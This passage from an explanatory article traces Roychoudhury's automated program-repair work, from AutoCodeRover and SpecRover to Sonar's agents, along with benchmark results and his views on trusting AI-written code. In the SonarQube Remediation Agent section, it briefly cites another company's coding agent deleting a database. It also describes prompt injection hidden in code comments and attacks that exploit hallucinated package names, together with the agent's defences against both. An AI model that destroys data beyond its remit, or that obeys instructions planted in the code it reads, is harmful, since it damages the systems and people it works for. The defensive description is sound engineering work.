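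Roychoudhury's group found autonomy more useful for security flaws. In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), including three co-authors from Google, adapted AutoCodeRover to repair flaws found by Google's fuzzing service. A fuzzer's report contains little more than the type of crash and the chain of function calls that led to it. The adapted agent, CodeRover-S, therefore runs the crashing input and records which functions call which. It also tests every patch with that input.

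CodeRover-S stopped the crash in 52.4% of 588 real cases, and the researchers concluded that an agent's freedom helped more than the fixed steps of Agentless. However, some of the patches may only disable a feature, as some of SPR's did, so the share of correct repairs may be lower. The study also found that a program can still crash after a patch that closely resembles the developer's, which is a good reason to test patches by running them instead of scoring their similarity. A later version of the study appeared at ICSE in 2026.

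SWE-agent took the opposite approach, giving the LLM general tools and letting it decide how to work. As models improved, the AutoCodeRover team moved in this direction. In *Introducing Sonar Foundation Agent*, Ruan explains that the two stages had suited the LLMs of early 2024, which lost track of code they had read earlier and sometimes never wrote a patch. By late 2025 the two stages were no longer necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had screened for quality, the two-stage design resolved about 58%, while a single agent with a freer workflow resolved 70% using the same LLM. Letting the model think for longer did not help until the team also shortened the detailed instructions, which raised the score to 75%.

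The resulting Sonar Foundation Agent can run any shell command and edit files. It keeps AutoCodeRover's search by class and method, but that search may no longer add much. The SWE-bench team's mini-SWE-agent, only 100 lines of Python, scored 65% on Verified in July 2025. The research company Vals AI ran mini-SWE-agent with many models, giving it only a shell. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it resolved 70.0% at $0.81 per issue, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), against 75% at $1.26 for Sonar's agent. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was smaller, with 76.4% for mini-SWE-agent and 79.2% for Sonar's agent. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives 76.8% for the same model in the benchmark team's own run.

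Sonar's advantage with Opus 4.5 is 12 to 14 issues out of 500, which could be chance. Ruan does not report a run without the code-structure search, so any real advantage might come from the agent's instructions or its emphasis on testing instead. The cost advantage of 2024 has also gone, at least on these figures. The newest models do far better even with only a shell and no special tools, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 97.0% of the issues that way. More elaborate agents can do worse than simple ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the simple agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. On this benchmark, the choice of model now matters much more than code-structure search.

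Roychoudhury had partly anticipated this. In their 2025 article, he and his colleagues conceded that LLMs could take over some of the abilities agents then supplied, and they suggested building more ambitious agents that handle many kinds of software work.

*Unified Software Engineering agent as AI Software Engineer* (Applis, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Roychoudhury co-authored, introduces an agent called USEagent. It turns AutoCodeRover's fixed stages into separate actions, such as editing code or running tests, and lets an LLM choose their order. Each action is a recognisable programming task, so a person can follow what the agent did more easily than by reading a long list of shell commands.

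USEagent resolved 33.3% of 1,271 tasks, which included writing tests and completing unfinished fixes as well as resolving issues. OpenHands, a general agent with shell access, resolved 26.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, USEagent scored 45.6% and AutoCodeRover 46.2%, so USEagent could do more kinds of work and was almost as good at resolving issues.

### The leaderboard claim

In June 2026, NUS Computing wrote that the Sonar Foundation Agent "holds the #1 position" on SWE-bench Verified. Sonar (2026) had made this claim in February, announcing that the agent ranked first on the benchmark site's "unfiltered" list with 79.2%. Sonar also called this the highest score recorded, but four days later OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best result at 80.9%.

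By June the claim was well out of date if it referred to the best score. On 16 June, eight days before NUS's article, Digital Applied (2026) reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. By September, 27 entries on Vals AI's list were above 79.2%. Sonar may still have led the benchmark site's unfiltered list, but the site now defaults to a list in which every model runs in the same simple agent.

The benchmark has serious faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found material problems in 59.4% of those it audited. Some tests require a function name that does not appear in the issue, and others check for features that nobody requested. Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a developer's fix from memory.

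The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, so the highest scores may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too.

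### SonarQube Remediation Agent

The benchmark scores are for the Foundation Agent, which Sonar describes as research and does not sell. The commercial product, SonarQube Remediation Agent, shares some of its technology but keeps more of AutoCodeRover's original restrictions on what the agent can do. In *AutoCodeRover: Agentic Program Repair for SonarQube Issues*, Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2026) explain that they gave it a limited set of actions because it works on companies' private code with nobody approving each step. They cite a case in which another company's agent deleted a database.

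The agent starts when a programmer proposes a change that fails SonarQube's checks. The checks may find hundreds of problems, so the agent groups those that are close together in the code. For each group, it finds the relevant code and writes a patch, and SonarQube checks whether the patch solved a problem without causing new ones. The agent merges the successful patches, retries the remaining problems and explains each change. Only the programmer who proposed the original change can accept the fixes.

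Other safeguards deal with weaknesses of LLMs. An LLM may invent the name of a software package, which an attacker could then use to publish harmful code, so the agent discards any patch that adds an unfamiliar package. Comments in the code could also contain hidden instructions to the LLM. The agent replaces comments with meaningless labels while it works, so it cannot deal with warnings about the comments themselves.

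In a demonstration on Mozilla's PDF.js, a PDF viewer, the agent spent 10 minutes on problems that SonarQube estimated would take a programmer 91 minutes. The difference does not measure time saved, because nobody timed a programmer and someone still has to review the patches. One client reported that the agent had cut its estimated backlog of repair work by about 1,250 hours, or 4%.

Mirchev and colleagues give no overall success rate. At the product's launch, Sonar (2026) reported a false positive rate of 3.2%, but this seems to refer to false alarms from SonarQube's checks, not bad fixes. A separate academic agent, CodeCureAgent, provides some evidence that the task is feasible. Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) inspected its handling of 291 SonarQube warnings in Java projects and found 86.3% of the fixes correct.

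Mirchev and colleagues date the first trial with clients to July 2025 and a wider beta to October 2025. Sarkar's Sonar blog post *Beyond finding issues* (2026) dates the closed beta to February 2026, probably because the date refers to a later stage of the rollout. Sonar launched the product globally in May 2026 at ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore. The company has also created research jobs in Singapore.

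Roychoudhury remained a full-time professor at NUS after the sale and became an adviser to Sonar in 2025, according to his Researchr profile. He still held the role on 24 June 2026, when NUS Computing called him Sonar's Senior Science Advisor. In a later notice about the Software Engineering Academy, NUS Computing wrote that he "served" as an adviser. It is unclear whether he has left the role, because that sentence recounts AutoCodeRover's history and does not mention a departure.

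## His views on when AI-written code can be trusted

Sonar's agent writes fixes, but a programmer has to approve them. Roychoudhury's recent writing is about what evidence the programmer needs and how much of it AI can supply. He sets out his argument in *Agentic AI Software Engineers*, an opinion article written with Corina Păsăreanu, Michael Pradel and Baishakhi Ray for the May 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. The article and his related papers and talks cover whether code is correct, secure and explainable, but not wider risks from AI such as loss of human control.

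### Why trust matters more now

Over the past fifty years, programs have grown to hundreds of millions of lines, and software engineers have put much of their effort into managing that scale. With AI, programmers write less code themselves and assemble more of it from parts supplied by LLMs or other untrusted sources. Roychoudhury and his three co-authors therefore expect the emphasis to be "not only on programming at scale, but increasingly on programming with trust". This final wording is slightly more cautious than that of a 2025 version, which described trust as at least as important as scale.

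People also make mistakes in code, but in the 2025 version the authors suggest that programmers trust human code more, partly because they can pass the blame. They can ask the person who wrote it to explain or correct it, and they know that person's reputation. The authors concede that this no longer works when the person leaves the organisation. Willison similarly argues that a computer can never be held accountable, so the person using the agent must be. Better testing can make up for an LLM's lack of reputation, but a person must still be accountable for the result.

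The article also repeats a claim by the behavioural scientist Lindsay Kohler that trust is the key barrier to adopting AI. The authors add that in software, the doubters are developers, not managers. But in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools for development or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy, as IBM's *What is agentic engineering?* reports. Distrust may affect how much developers let an agent do unsupervised more than whether they use AI at all.

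### Four kinds of evidence

The 2025 version describes four ways to earn trust. An invented function that transfers money between two accounts shows how they differ.

An agent can write tests along with the code. For example, a test might move $10 out of an account holding $100 and check that $90 remains. If the test fails, the code, the test, or both are wrong, but if it passes, the programmer knows only that the code handles this case.

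The agent can also infer a specification. A user's request usually describes the whole system, not what each function should do. From the request and the surrounding code, the agent might infer that a transfer must leave the total unchanged and never overdraw an account. The inferred specification explains why the code is written as it is, and the programmer can use it to check the expected results in the tests.

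A formal proof would show that both conditions hold for every balance and every amount. The authors suggest having LLMs write code together with the statements needed to prove it, in languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus, whose tools check the proof automatically.

Guardrails address security by filtering out malicious instructions before they reach the LLM and scanning the code it returns for vulnerabilities. They would not reveal that the function transfers the wrong amount.

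People can also trust code too much. Ray and Roychoudhury (2026), in their slides *Agentic AI SE*, list over-reliance among the article's human factors, along with familiarity and team practice. Ray takes this concern further in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Ray and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which counts AutoCodeRover among the earlier agents, calls for designers to build in ethics from the start so that people place "appropriate trust" in AI teammates.

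Roychoudhury studied developers' trust in automated repair before LLMs became common coding tools. In a 2022 study with Yannic Noller, Ridwan Shariffdeen and Xiang Gao, he surveyed about 100 people, mostly software developers. Most would accept a repair tool that took less than 30 minutes, according to *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024). The survey also asked which materials besides the patch would increase their trust. The SpecRover tool, a successor to AutoCodeRover, produces several such materials.

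### How SpecRover infers intent

AutoCodeRover treated a program's structure as an implicit specification, while SpecRover writes an explicit one, function by function. In one example, a user reported that a function for comparing groupings of data in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, crashed on text labels because the library tried to convert the letter "b" to a number.

1. **Reproduce the fault.** One LLM agent writes a test that triggers the crash.
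2. **Infer the intent.** A second agent searches the code. For each function it reads, it describes how the function should behave if the issue is to be resolved. Here it concluded that `check_array` should skip the conversion when the data contains text.
3. **Write a patch.** A third agent receives the faulty function and this description. Its first patch dealt with one conversion but missed another later in the function.
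4. **Review it.** A reviewer agent runs the test on the program with and without the patch. It saw that the crash remained and explained why, and the third agent then fixed both conversions.

SpecRover also runs the project's existing tests and tries again if the patch breaks something. The reviewer's instructions warn that both the new test and the patch may be wrong. In an example from the mathematics library SymPy, the test compared an object with a piece of text, so no patch could pass it. The reviewer rejected the test and approved the patch, which was correct.

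SpecRover resolved 31% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with AutoCodeRover's original 19%. However, SpecRover mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and AutoCodeRover used GPT-4, so the newer model may account for much of the gain. Ruan and colleagues checked the inferred intent more directly by comparing it with the titles that developers gave their own fixes. The two expressed similar intent in 72 of 101 cases. They included only cases where SpecRover had changed the right methods, so the figure probably overstates how often SpecRover infers an issue's intent correctly.

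They tested the reviewer on 119 issues for which SpecRover had produced a test:

| | Correct patch | Incorrect patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted | 26 | 26 |
| Reviewer did not accept | 16 | 51 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted patches that are correct, here 26 of 52, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of correct patches that the reviewer accepts, here 26 of 42, or 62%. Ruan and colleagues compare the 50% with 27% for Agentless, which presents every patch to the user. This comparison overstates the reviewer's contribution, because 35% of the patches for these 119 issues were correct before any review. The reviewer's selection raised that share to 50% but excluded 16 correct patches.

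### Why precision comes first

In his 2026 slides, Roychoudhury recommends sending programmers only the patches that the reviewer accepts. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent writes 100 patches and 20 are correct. Without a reviewer, a programmer has to reject 80 bad patches to find the 20 good ones. Now a reviewer accepts 24 patches, of which 18 are correct:

```
precision = 18 / 24 = 75%
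recall    = 18 / 20 = 90%
```

The programmer now has six bad patches to reject and loses two good ones. A stricter reviewer might accept only 15 patches, all of them correct. Precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 75%. The programmer would have to fix three more bugs by hand, as they would without an agent. But they would no longer have to spend time reviewing the six bad patches, or risk missing one and letting it into the product.

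Ray and Roychoudhury list "Agent precision is more important than recall" among the discussion points from a Singapore roundtable in January 2026. They also advise that an agent had "better say no than hallucinate". The ranking depends on how much harm a missed repair would do. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a team may prefer a doubtful patch to none. Recall still matters, since a reviewer that accepts almost nothing is of little use, however precise.

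### Using AI to check AI

In his 2025 paper on agentic AI, Roychoudhury predicts an explosion of AI-generated code and proposes using AI to verify it. A reviewer agent does this on a small scale. He thinks making the coding agent more reliable would not be enough, because new code can also cause errors when programmers combine it with older, human-written code.

His 2026 slides sketch the design. A validation agent infers the intent behind a change and expresses it as plain language, a formal contract or a logical condition. It then calls on a testing agent and a verification agent, and any failures go back to a repair agent. Sonar, which he has advised, sells code verification, so there is a clear commercial interest here. The 2025 paper states his role at the company. He had been working on verification since his doctoral thesis, long before he advised Sonar.

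The checking agent may make mistakes too. In two studies published in 2026, his group limited the effect of such mistakes by testing the LLM's output against something more reliable.

*Agentic Concolic Execution*, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, uses LLMs to generate test inputs for finding bugs. Concolic execution runs a program on a concrete input and records the conditions that determined its path. It then reverses one condition and solves for an input that takes a different path. Conventional tools translate each operation into logic, which is very difficult when a program uses several languages or external libraries.

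Their example program counts the numbers a computer can represent between two inputs, and has a bug that appears when there are 20 or fewer. For the inputs 1.00 and 1.00001 there are 84, so the program repeats its loop 84 times and a conventional tool accumulates hundreds of conditions. Their system, ConcoLLMic, replaces these conditions with one request in ordinary language to find two numbers with fewer than 20 representable numbers between them. An LLM agent then works out an input using tools, including a constraint solver. ConcoLLMic runs the program on that input, so a wrong answer wastes a test but does not produce a false crash report.

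On 12 real software systems, ConcoLLMic covered 115% to 233% more code than conventional tools of this kind and 81% more than the fuzzer AFL++. It also found 11 previously unknown bugs. According to the project page, *ConcoLLMic*, each test case cost about $0.21 on average, and the system needed about four hours, compared with 48 for KLEE and AFL++.

**Proving code correct.** Testing cannot show that no bugs remain. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoRocq, an agent that writes proofs for Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. A separate tool, Frama-C, first turns a C program and its specification into lemmas, the statements to prove. AutoRocq uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether to try a proof step or search Rocq's libraries for a useful fact. If Rocq rejects a step, the agent uses the error message to revise it.

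One of the lemmas amounts to the claim that a whole number from −9 to 10 must be 10 if its square is at least 100. AutoRocq proved it in 157 seconds, while an expert took 20 minutes. Of the 59 steps AutoRocq tried, 48 failed, but they didn't make the proof invalid because Rocq accepts only valid steps.

AutoRocq proved 198 of 641 lemmas (31%) from 131 C programs, 10.6% more than the best rival, at an average cost of $1.22 per lemma. The programs were short, averaging 43 lines. Of 60 lemmas from the Linux kernel, it proved 12, or 18 with help from an additional automatic prover. A program is verified only when all its lemmas are proved, so these results are still far from automatic verification of whole systems.

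General coding agents have since written much longer proofs. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, had Claude Code prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She guided the agent but wrote none of the proof herself, and it produced about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours. Experts had spent several months on a related proof, which the agent used as a template. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) likewise gives whole lemmas to Claude Code without specialising it for proofs. But *RAIN* (2026) reports that connecting a general agent to Rocq is not enough for whole projects, and adds a light layer of specialised support. As with AutoCodeRover, better models may reduce the need for a specialised agent.

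Roychoudhury is continuing this work in AI for Program Reasoning, his new programme with Cadar. In his slides, he gives its aim as "Automatic verification of automatically generated code!" and describes discovering lemmas as a research frontier, whereas automated proof search already exists. For example, in the proof about squares, AutoRocq found the facts it needed in Rocq's libraries, while the expert invented two helper lemmas. When no library contains the right lemma, an agent has to invent one. Roychoudhury suggests that a program's classes and methods could help it choose.

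### When the specification is wrong

An LLM that infers a function's intent from its code may mistake a bug for intended behavior. If a money-transfer function charges a fee twice, the LLM may conclude that customers are supposed to pay twice. SpecRover partly addresses this by also reading the user's complaint and inferring how the function should behave to resolve it. Ray and Roychoudhury recommend a "convergence of evidence" from tests, proofs, static analysis (checking code without running it) and AI review.

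Convergence helps most when the sources make different mistakes. In SpecRover, the same LLM usually writes the test, the inferred intent, the patch and the review, so one misunderstanding can affect all four. Sometimes the issue description doesn't contain enough information to infer the intent. Of the 207 Lite issues SpecRover failed to resolve, 107 had ambiguous descriptions. Roychoudhury's 2025 paper suggests that agents could help clarify requirements, but when the description is ambiguous, they may have to ask a person.

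Proofs have a related weakness, because a function can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless. In the earlier example, a transfer function that does nothing would satisfy both conditions, since the total stays the same and no account goes overdrawn. The AutoRocq study does not test whether an agent can avoid this problem, because its C programs came with specifications of correct behaviour. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a research roadmap that Păsăreanu co-wrote, treats verification as only one of three areas that researchers must combine.

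### Human review and cognitive debt

The *Communications* article repeats the 2025 version's statement that fully automated AI software engineers are "not yet widely deployed in industrial practice". Even Sonar's agent, which the company launched globally in May 2026, is not fully automated, because a programmer still has to approve its fixes.

Even when the checks succeed and a programmer approves the result, the team may not understand its own code. In June 2026 Ray and Roychoudhury identified this "cognitive debt" as a problem that coding agents create. It is distinct from technical debt, which is the future work caused by shortcuts in code. They note that users mostly read an agent's own explanation of its work, and they question whether these explanations are sufficient or trustworthy. They raise the idea of extracting property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated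 inputs, and presenting them in plain language. For the transfer function, the programmer might read that money leaving one account always arrives in the other, and a tool could test whether the code follows that rule.
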